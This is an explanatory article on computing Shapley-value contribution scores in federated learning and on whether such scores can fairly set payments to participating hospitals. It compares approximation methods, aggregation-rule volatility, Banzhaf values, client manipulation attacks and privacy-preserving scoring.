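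Cheng and colleagues compared GTG-Shapley with full enumeration for 16 clients on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation was 0.81, which means that a typical client was about three places from its rank under full enumeration. Enumerating all 65,536 coalitions took 18,500 seconds, or 0.28 seconds each. That is enough time to test a rebuilt model but not to train one, so the full enumeration must also have used rebuilt models. The 0.81 therefore reflects only the error from sampling and truncation. Rebuilding models instead of training them would add further error.

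HGS-Shapley, which the same paper proposes, reached a rank correlation of 0.985 in that test. But it depends on clients having distinguishable updates, and its rank correlation fell to 0.45 with IID data.

### A hundred clients and no exact answer

Exact values are infeasible to compute for a hundred clients, so Wei and colleagues tested the approximations another way. They gave 5% of the clients no data, so these should score zero, and gave another 5% copies of other clients' data, so these should score the same as the clients they copied. With a budget of about 460 evaluations, IPSS came closest to meeting these two conditions, and its running time rose only 2.4-fold between 20 and 100 clients.

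The test is easy to pass without measuring contributions. Equal division among the clients that have data passes it perfectly, as does multiplying every score by ten or reversing the ranking of all the clients with no copy. The test covers only fifteen of the hundred clients, the five empty ones and the five pairs, so the other 85 can have any scores.

The test also penalises random errors and misses systematic ones. Permutation sampling is right on average, but 460 evaluations cover fewer than five complete orders of a hundred clients. In so few orders, two clients with identical data will rarely occupy equivalent positions, so their scores will differ. Scoring each client by its gain when alone ignores overlap, yet always gives the two clients equal scores. The test would also miss the specialist hospital's lost credit under IPSS, because the specialist is neither empty nor a copy of another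 client.

Cheng and colleagues placed "heroes", clients with rare and useful data, among 100 simulated hospitals with chest X-rays. A randomly chosen hero outscored a randomly chosen ordinary client about 80% of the time under GTG-Shapley and 99% under HGS-Shapley. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether a hero's score is twice an ordinary client's or 148 times as large. For a reference ranking, they sampled 10,000 joining orders, which is feasible only because rebuilding a model is much quicker than training one.

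A federation of a hundred clients could test an approximation on eight of them. Retraining all the coalitions of those eight takes 254 runs and gives their exact Shapley values, which the federation can compare with the results of running the approximation on only those eight. This test includes real overlaps between clients' datasets, although errors may be larger with a hundred clients than with eight.

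### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how many training runs the federation can afford and on whether the server sees individual updates.

| Situation | Method | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about ten clients, training takes minutes | Enumerate all coalitions | 2ⁿ − 2 |
| Ten to twenty clients, or fewer with slow training | Retrain a chosen sample | At least 2n, if affordable |
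| Repeated training is unaffordable, parameters can be averaged, server sees each update | Rebuild models in every round | None |
| Decision trees | Enumerate or retrain a sample | As above |
| Secure aggregation | Retrain coalitions of several clients | As many as affordable |

Small federations should compute the Shapley value exactly, by training a model on every subset of clients. With three clients, this takes only six extra models, too few to justify the error of any approximation in the 2025 comparison. With six clients, it takes 62, which is less than three days of training if each model takes an hour. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) also computes exact Shapley values in every round, because cross-silo federations have few participants.

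Exact computation is usually practical for tree models as well. With ten clients on Adult, Wei and colleagues computed exact values in 38 minutes by training an XGBoost model for every subset of clients. IPSS took five seconds but had an error of 0.12, and hospitals dividing money can wait 38 minutes for exact values. At the same speed per model, fifteen clients would take about 20 hours.

If a federation of ten clients is limited to thirty training runs, it should start with the ten single clients and the ten groups of nine. These runs show how much each client adds when it joins first and when it joins last. If models trained on single clients come close to the joint model's utility, and no client adds much when it joins last, IPSS is a reasonable way to finish. Otherwise, the last ten runs should go to coalitions of two to eight clients, each paired with its complement, and the server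 should use a formula that keeps the total credit correct when some coalitions are skipped.

When a training run takes days, the server can rebuild the coalition models instead of retraining them. With ten clients or fewer, it can test every coalition in every round, which avoids GTG-Shapley's thresholds and sampling error. With more clients, Lin and colleagues recommend Owen or permutation sampling with truncation. Rebuilt scores are good enough for choosing clients or finding bad data. Before using them to pay clients, the server should retrain at least the models that leave out one client, because rebuilt scores may be far from the retraining values and, as Geimer and colleagues note, change with the rule for combining updates.

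*Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* explains that secure aggregation rules out most methods that rebuild coalition models. Retraining is still possible because the server needs only each coalition's combined model. IPSS is a poor fit because it begins by training a model on each client alone, which exposes that client's model. The clients could have a trusted third party test those models, or accept scores that leave out what each client achieves by itself.

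With a hundred clients, 460 retraining runs take a little over three days at ten minutes each, or 19 days at an hour each, and planted clients are still a weak check on the result. The clients could instead form eight groups, for example by region, and compute exact scores for the groups in 254 runs. The members of each group would then have to agree on how to divide their share.

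## Can clients be paid by these scores?

A federation that uses scores to choose clients for the next training round can tolerate mistakes, because a bad choice wastes one round. Mistakes matter more when the scores determine payment. A hospital that receives €20,000 of a €100,000 fee when it expected €35,000 will ask whether a second training run would have given the same result, and whether a rival could have influenced it. It may also refuse to let the server inspect its updates just to calculate a score.

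### The averaging rule can move half the reward

A server can combine updates using rules other than federated averaging. Some rules carry over part of the previous round's change, and some take the median of the clients' values for each parameter. Krum, a defence against malicious clients, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, compared eight rules in more than 20,000 training runs. They split four public image collections among three or five clients, computed Shapley values from rebuilt models in every round, and converted each client's total into a percentage of the reward.

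Changing only the aggregation rule shifted a client's share by as much as half of the total reward in some federations with three clients. Federated averaging agreed with other rules more often than most did, but its shares still differed from theirs by up to 30% of the total, or €30,000 of a €100,000 fee.

Geimer and colleagues argue that the aggregation rule should not affect the scores if the data, the model and the objective stay the same. That claim is too strong for Krum, which discards every update but one, but it is a fair objection when rules reach about the same accuracy. Scoring round by round is a likely cause of the differences between such rules. If two rules gave every coalition's finished model the same accuracy, their retraining values would be the same, but their round-by-round scores could still differ. Ordinary training noise may also explain part of the spread, since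 Geimer and colleagues did not compare two runs under the same rule.

Geimer and colleagues later proposed FedRandom as a remedy. They treat the result under each rule as a noisy measurement of a client's true contribution and average many of them, but training once under each of the eight rules gives only eight measurements. FedRandom draws one of five rules at random in every round, so each training run follows a different sequence of rules and the server can repeat the training as often as it likes. Across 324 scenarios with 30 runs each, the shares varied less between FedRandom runs than between the eight rules in 303 scenarios (94%).

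Part of that improvement comes from the choice of rules. The five rules did best in the 2024 study, while the eight include Krum, which did much worse than the others. Mixing five rules within every run also makes the runs more alike, and they can give the same wrong answer.

Geimer and colleagues measured how far the clients' shares of the credit were from their shares of the data, which they took as the truth. FedRandom came closer than the eight-rule average in 275 scenarios. According to the abstract, the improvement was more than a third in half of all scenarios, but the averages in the paper's results show one that large in only 3 of 36 settings. The choice of truth is a bigger problem, because if record counts were the true contribution, honest hospitals could divide the money by record counts and would not need the training runs.

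FedRandom doesn't always beat equal division. The 2024 study gives a formula for the average distance between equal shares and size-based shares. For three clients with datasets of nearly equal size, that distance is at most 0.05, while FedRandom's average distance from size-based shares on CIFAR-10 was about 0.34. When the datasets differ greatly in size, FedRandom does better, at 0.21 compared with about 0.4 for equal shares.

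A federation of five clients could make better use of the 30 runs by training a model for each of its 30 partial coalitions, which would give the exact retraining values.

### Equal scores for unequal clients

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tested whether GTG-Shapley scores reflect differences that are plain to see. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with five clients, one of which held half the data, and repeated the experiment ten times. They compared GTG-Shapley with a score based on the cosine similarity between a client's update and the average one. These are the mean scores under federated averaging, scaled to add up to 1:

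| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 18.5% | 51.1% | 14.0% | 6.1% | 10.3% |
| GTG-Shapley | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.219 |
| Cosine-based score | 0.170 | 0.556 | 0.128 | 0.054 | 0.091 |

The client with half the data got the lowest GTG-Shapley score, though all five scores are so close to 0.2 that their order means little. Pejo and colleagues take this as a sign that GTG-Shapley measures the quality of data rather than its quantity.

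An experiment by Pejo and colleagues makes it hard to accept GTG-Shapley scores as a basis for paying clients. They gave five clients equal amounts of similar data and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels with random ones. The clients' scores were 0.203, 0.193, 0.197, 0.218 and 0.189, respectively. The client with 75% random labels scored highest, and the client with only random labels scored almost as high as the client with none. Paying by these scores would in effect divide the money equally, with some noise. Pejo and colleagues did not compute exact Shapley values, so the size of the error is unknown, but a client with only random labels can hardly have earned nearly a fifth of the reward.

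The cosine-based score followed both the data shares and the label noise. The match with the data shares is less impressive, because federated averaging weights each update by the client's number of examples, so the average tends to point toward the largest client's update.

Pejo and colleagues also repeated the scoring under other aggregation rules and found that GTG-Shapley scores hardly changed. Those scores are always about 0.2 and so have little room to change, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2024 study.

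### The Banzhaf value as an answer to noise

Even with a fixed rule, a score is uncertain because both the training and the approximation are random, as Pejo points out. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia studied the noise from training alone by estimating the values of 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the order of the images was almost entirely random.

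Clients' Shapley values are much easier to tell apart than those of single images. With ten clients, if the random seed adds noise of 0.01 to every coalition's accuracy, the exact Shapley values change by only about 2.5% of a typical score.

Wang and Jia compare rules by their safety margin, the smallest change to the utilities that could reverse the order of two players when one outperforms the other by at least a set amount, on average, at every coalition size. They measure the change by the length of the vector of changes in utility. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, the rules that satisfy every Shapley axiom except efficiency.

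The difference comes from how each value weights coalitions. For one of ten clients, the Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on the client's gain when alone, so an error in that one utility matters a lot. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly over all 512 coalitions the client could join. For ten clients, the definition gives the Banzhaf value a margin 2.7 times that of the Shapley value and 16 times that of leave-one-out. With five clients, its margin is only 15% larger than the Shapley value's, and with three it is no larger. Federations small enough to compute exact values therefore gain little from switching to the Banzhaf value.

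The Banzhaf value does not satisfy the efficiency axiom, which hospitals dividing a fee can hardly do without. The three hospitals' Banzhaf values add up to only 0.015 less than the total, but the gap can be much wider. If ten hospitals hold identical data worth 0.86, each adds something only to the empty coalition, so each has a Banzhaf value of 0.0017, and together they account for 2% of the gain.

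Rescaling the ten Banzhaf scores to sum to 0.86 multiplies both the scores and their noise by about 50. With the same noise of 0.01 per utility, each hospital's payment would vary by about a third, compared with 2.5% under the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value is better for ranking clients than for deciding how much to pay each one.

### Clients who know the validation data

A client that holds the server's validation data and knows the scoring formula can fit its update to that data instead of its own records. Pejo and colleagues tested this on the Adult census records with five clients. In a single round, it raised the client's GTG-Shapley score by 76% to 160% when the clients' data were IID and by 54% to 68% when they were not. Leave-one-out scores rose by larger percentages, mainly because they start close to zero.

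The threat model gives the client a lot of access. The client needed the complete validation set, and it can also see the other clients' updates before the server combines them. The client could have this access if it runs the server or works with the network provider.

Pejo and colleagues suggest that the client deserves its higher credit because the manipulation also improves the shared model's score on the validation data. But once a client has trained on the validation examples, which the server already had, that score no longer predicts how well the model works on new patients.

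A client can also try to lower a rival's score. The attack required the rival's update and only 1% to 3% of the validation data. Its effect was statistically significant whenever the clients' data were non-IID, because a rival with distinctive data is easier to single out. In every case, the attacker's own score fell by more than the rival's. Repeating the attack over many rounds degraded the shared model enough that a server monitoring the loss would notice. A client that only wants more money therefore has little reason to do this, though one that wants a competitor to leave might accept a lower score.

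Keeping the validation data away from clients would prevent most of this. Since the hospitals also have to agree that the data represent their patients, an outside party would probably have to hold the data.

### Misreporting during retraining

Clients can also cheat during retraining, because the server cannot see which records a client uses when it helps train a coalition's model. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client can raise its score by lying when the players are parts of a client's dataset, such as batches of records, and the client's score is the sum of its parts' scores.

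Suppose three clients hold four batches each, and the server trains a model on one batch from client 1 and four from the others. The server uses this model as a baseline for measuring what client 1's remaining batches add, so client 1 benefits if the model is bad. In general, a client gains from a worse model when its share of the batches in a coalition is smaller than its share of all the batches, and from a better model when its share is larger.

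Zheng and colleagues tested this with three clients, one of them lying in each run, and 11 or 12 batches. Under federated averaging, the liar secretly used all its data when it wanted a good model and spoiled its data when it wanted a bad one, which raised its Shapley value by 139%. In two other forms of federated learning, where clients hold different kinds of information, spoiling data alone raised it by 106% and 210%. By the efficiency axiom, the other clients together lost exactly what the liar gained.

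Their alternative, Truth-Shapley, works in two steps:

1. Compute the ordinary Shapley value of each client, using only coalitions of whole datasets.
2. Divide each client's value among its batches with a second Shapley calculation, in which the utility of a set of batches is the value the client would have had with only those.

A client's total now depends only on models that use all its data, and each of those models counts in its favour. Zheng and colleagues prove that a client wanting a high score for itself and low scores for the others then does best by using its true data every time. The proof assumes that the client believes its own full dataset gives the best model it can help train. They acknowledge that this excludes a client that also wants to damage the joint model. The assumption would also fail for a client that had obtained the validation data.

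Truth-Shapley keeps efficiency and additivity, but symmetry holds only between whole clients and between batches of the same client. Identical batches at two hospitals could therefore receive different values. The number of models to train still grows exponentially with the number of clients and batches. With three clients holding four batches each, Truth-Shapley uses 176 combinations of batches, compared with 4,096 for computing the Shapley value of each of the twelve batches directly.

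Paying hospitals does not require the second step, because Truth-Shapley gives each whole client its ordinary Shapley value, which takes eight models to compute for three clients. A federation that enumerates coalitions of whole clients is therefore already protected against this form of lying, under the same assumption.

### Scoring updates that the server cannot see

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot rebuild coalition models, but each client can calculate its gain when alone and its leave-one-out score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues build two new scores from the models used to calculate these two values, and the clients report the results to the server.

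The Fair-Private score is the average of a client's gain when alone and its leave-one-out score, scaled so that all clients' scores add up to the total gain. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but the scaling breaks additivity. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues state that no score can be additive, efficient and compatible with secure aggregation at once.

Everybody-Else is meant to stop clients from inflating their own scores. Let $g_j$ be the gain of client j alone, $g_{-j}$ the gain of everyone except j, and $g$ the gain of all N clients. Client j reports

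$$R_j = (g - g_j) + g_{-j}$$

which is large when the others can manage without it. A client's score is proportional to the sum of the other clients' reports:

$$\mathrm{EE}_i = g\,\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}R_j}{(N-1)\sum_{j}R_j}$$

For the three hospitals, the reports are 1.26, 1.06 and 1.06, and the scores come out as follows. The last column shows what happens if client 1 reports zero:

| | Shapley value | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Everybody-Else, client 1 lies |
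|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.270 | 0.430 |
| Client 2 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.295 | 0.215 |
| Client 3 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.295 | 0.215 |

Fair-Private comes very close to the Shapley value for the hospitals because they interact almost entirely in pairs. It does worse when the middle-sized coalitions matter. When the buyer pays €100,000 only for an accuracy of at least 0.85, Fair-Private gives client 3 the whole fee, although client 3's Shapley value is about €66,700. Like leave-one-out, Fair-Private also relies on selfish clients to report their scores honestly.

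The last column of the table shows that Everybody-Else does not solve this problem. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues count it as resistant to manipulation because the sum in the numerator leaves out the client's own report. But the denominator includes that report, so a client can increase its share of a fixed total by reporting a small number. Client 1 only has to claim that the whole improvement came from its update, and secure aggregation prevents the server from checking. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client can lower the others' scores this way and suggest anomaly detection or replacing the sum with a median.

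Everybody-Else also makes the scores more similar. When no report is negative, no client can receive more than 1/(N − 1) of the total. If one of ten hospitals supplies everything of value and the other nine hold useless records, the useful hospital gets 11.1% and each of the others gets 9.9%. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept that useless clients receive credit in exchange for resistance to manipulation.

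Their experiments mostly compare rankings, for which the compression matters less. With nine clients on three medical image collections and CIFAR-10, both scores had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with the retraining values, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. Round-by-round values from rebuilt models reached 0.97 or more. That is better than the 2025 comparison by Wei and colleagues would suggest, though a rank correlation ignores the size of the scores. When they compared the sizes of the scores, they first subtracted the lowest score from all the others, which hides the compression. Hospitals could not use that correction for payment, because the lowest-scoring one would always get nothing.

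Both scores also require the server to give every client the test set. A client then has most of what it needs to inflate its score by training on it, so protecting the updates in this way makes the scores easier to manipulate.

Earlier work tried to keep the updates secret by other means. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe a system in which several servers compute the scores on encrypted data, which takes a lot of computation. Another approach adds random noise to the updates before scoring, which makes the scores much less useful. FedGT, a method based on group testing, works with secure aggregation but reveals the combined updates of smaller groups, so each client is hidden among fewer others. Quality Inference relies on which clients take part in each round, so it can't work when all the hospitals take part every time.

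### Does any federation pay this way?

There seems to be no published account of a federation that pays its members by Shapley scores. Papers on the subject often mention MELLODDY, a project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained drug-discovery models together. Pejo and colleagues cite it as a case where fair scores are essential, but they do not say that anyone was paid according to such scores.

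The closest documented case is a system at Yidu Cloud, a Chinese medical technology company. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* that it has scored contributions since March 2021 and has served eight medical institutions. They also report that it evaluates contributions 2.84 times as fast as the best earlier method and that its models are 2.62% more accurate on average than those of the company's previous system. These results don't show how the institutions share money.

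Other systems include rewards in their design. *SI-ChainFL* (2026) proposes a scheme for sharing high-speed rail data that uses approximate Shapley values in its blockchain incentives, but it does not report any actual payments. The scheme's utility combines the prediction of rare events with the diversity, quality and timeliness of the data, so the railways would have to agree on how to weight them.

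*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* proposes rewards that are not Shapley values and need no test set. The reward for a pair of clients is based on how often their updates change the same parameter in the same direction, minus the agreement expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of parameters and chance would give 50%, the reward is 0.30 per parameter. Honest reporting earns the largest reward as long as most clients are honest and their reports agree more often than chance. The paper tested the method in a working factory inspection line, where five clients trained a model on 672 images to detect missing components on circuit boards. A low-quality client received a smaller reward and the others received similar ones, but the paper reports no actual payments. Rewarding agreement could also penalize a specialist hospital whose updates differ from the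 majority's because it has unusual patients, even though those patients make its data valuable.

Software is not the main obstacle, since Geimer et al. and Pejo et al. both published their code, written in Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning. But this is research code for simulated clients, and hospitals that wanted to use it to pay one another would have to add the test set, the payment rule and the protection against false reports.
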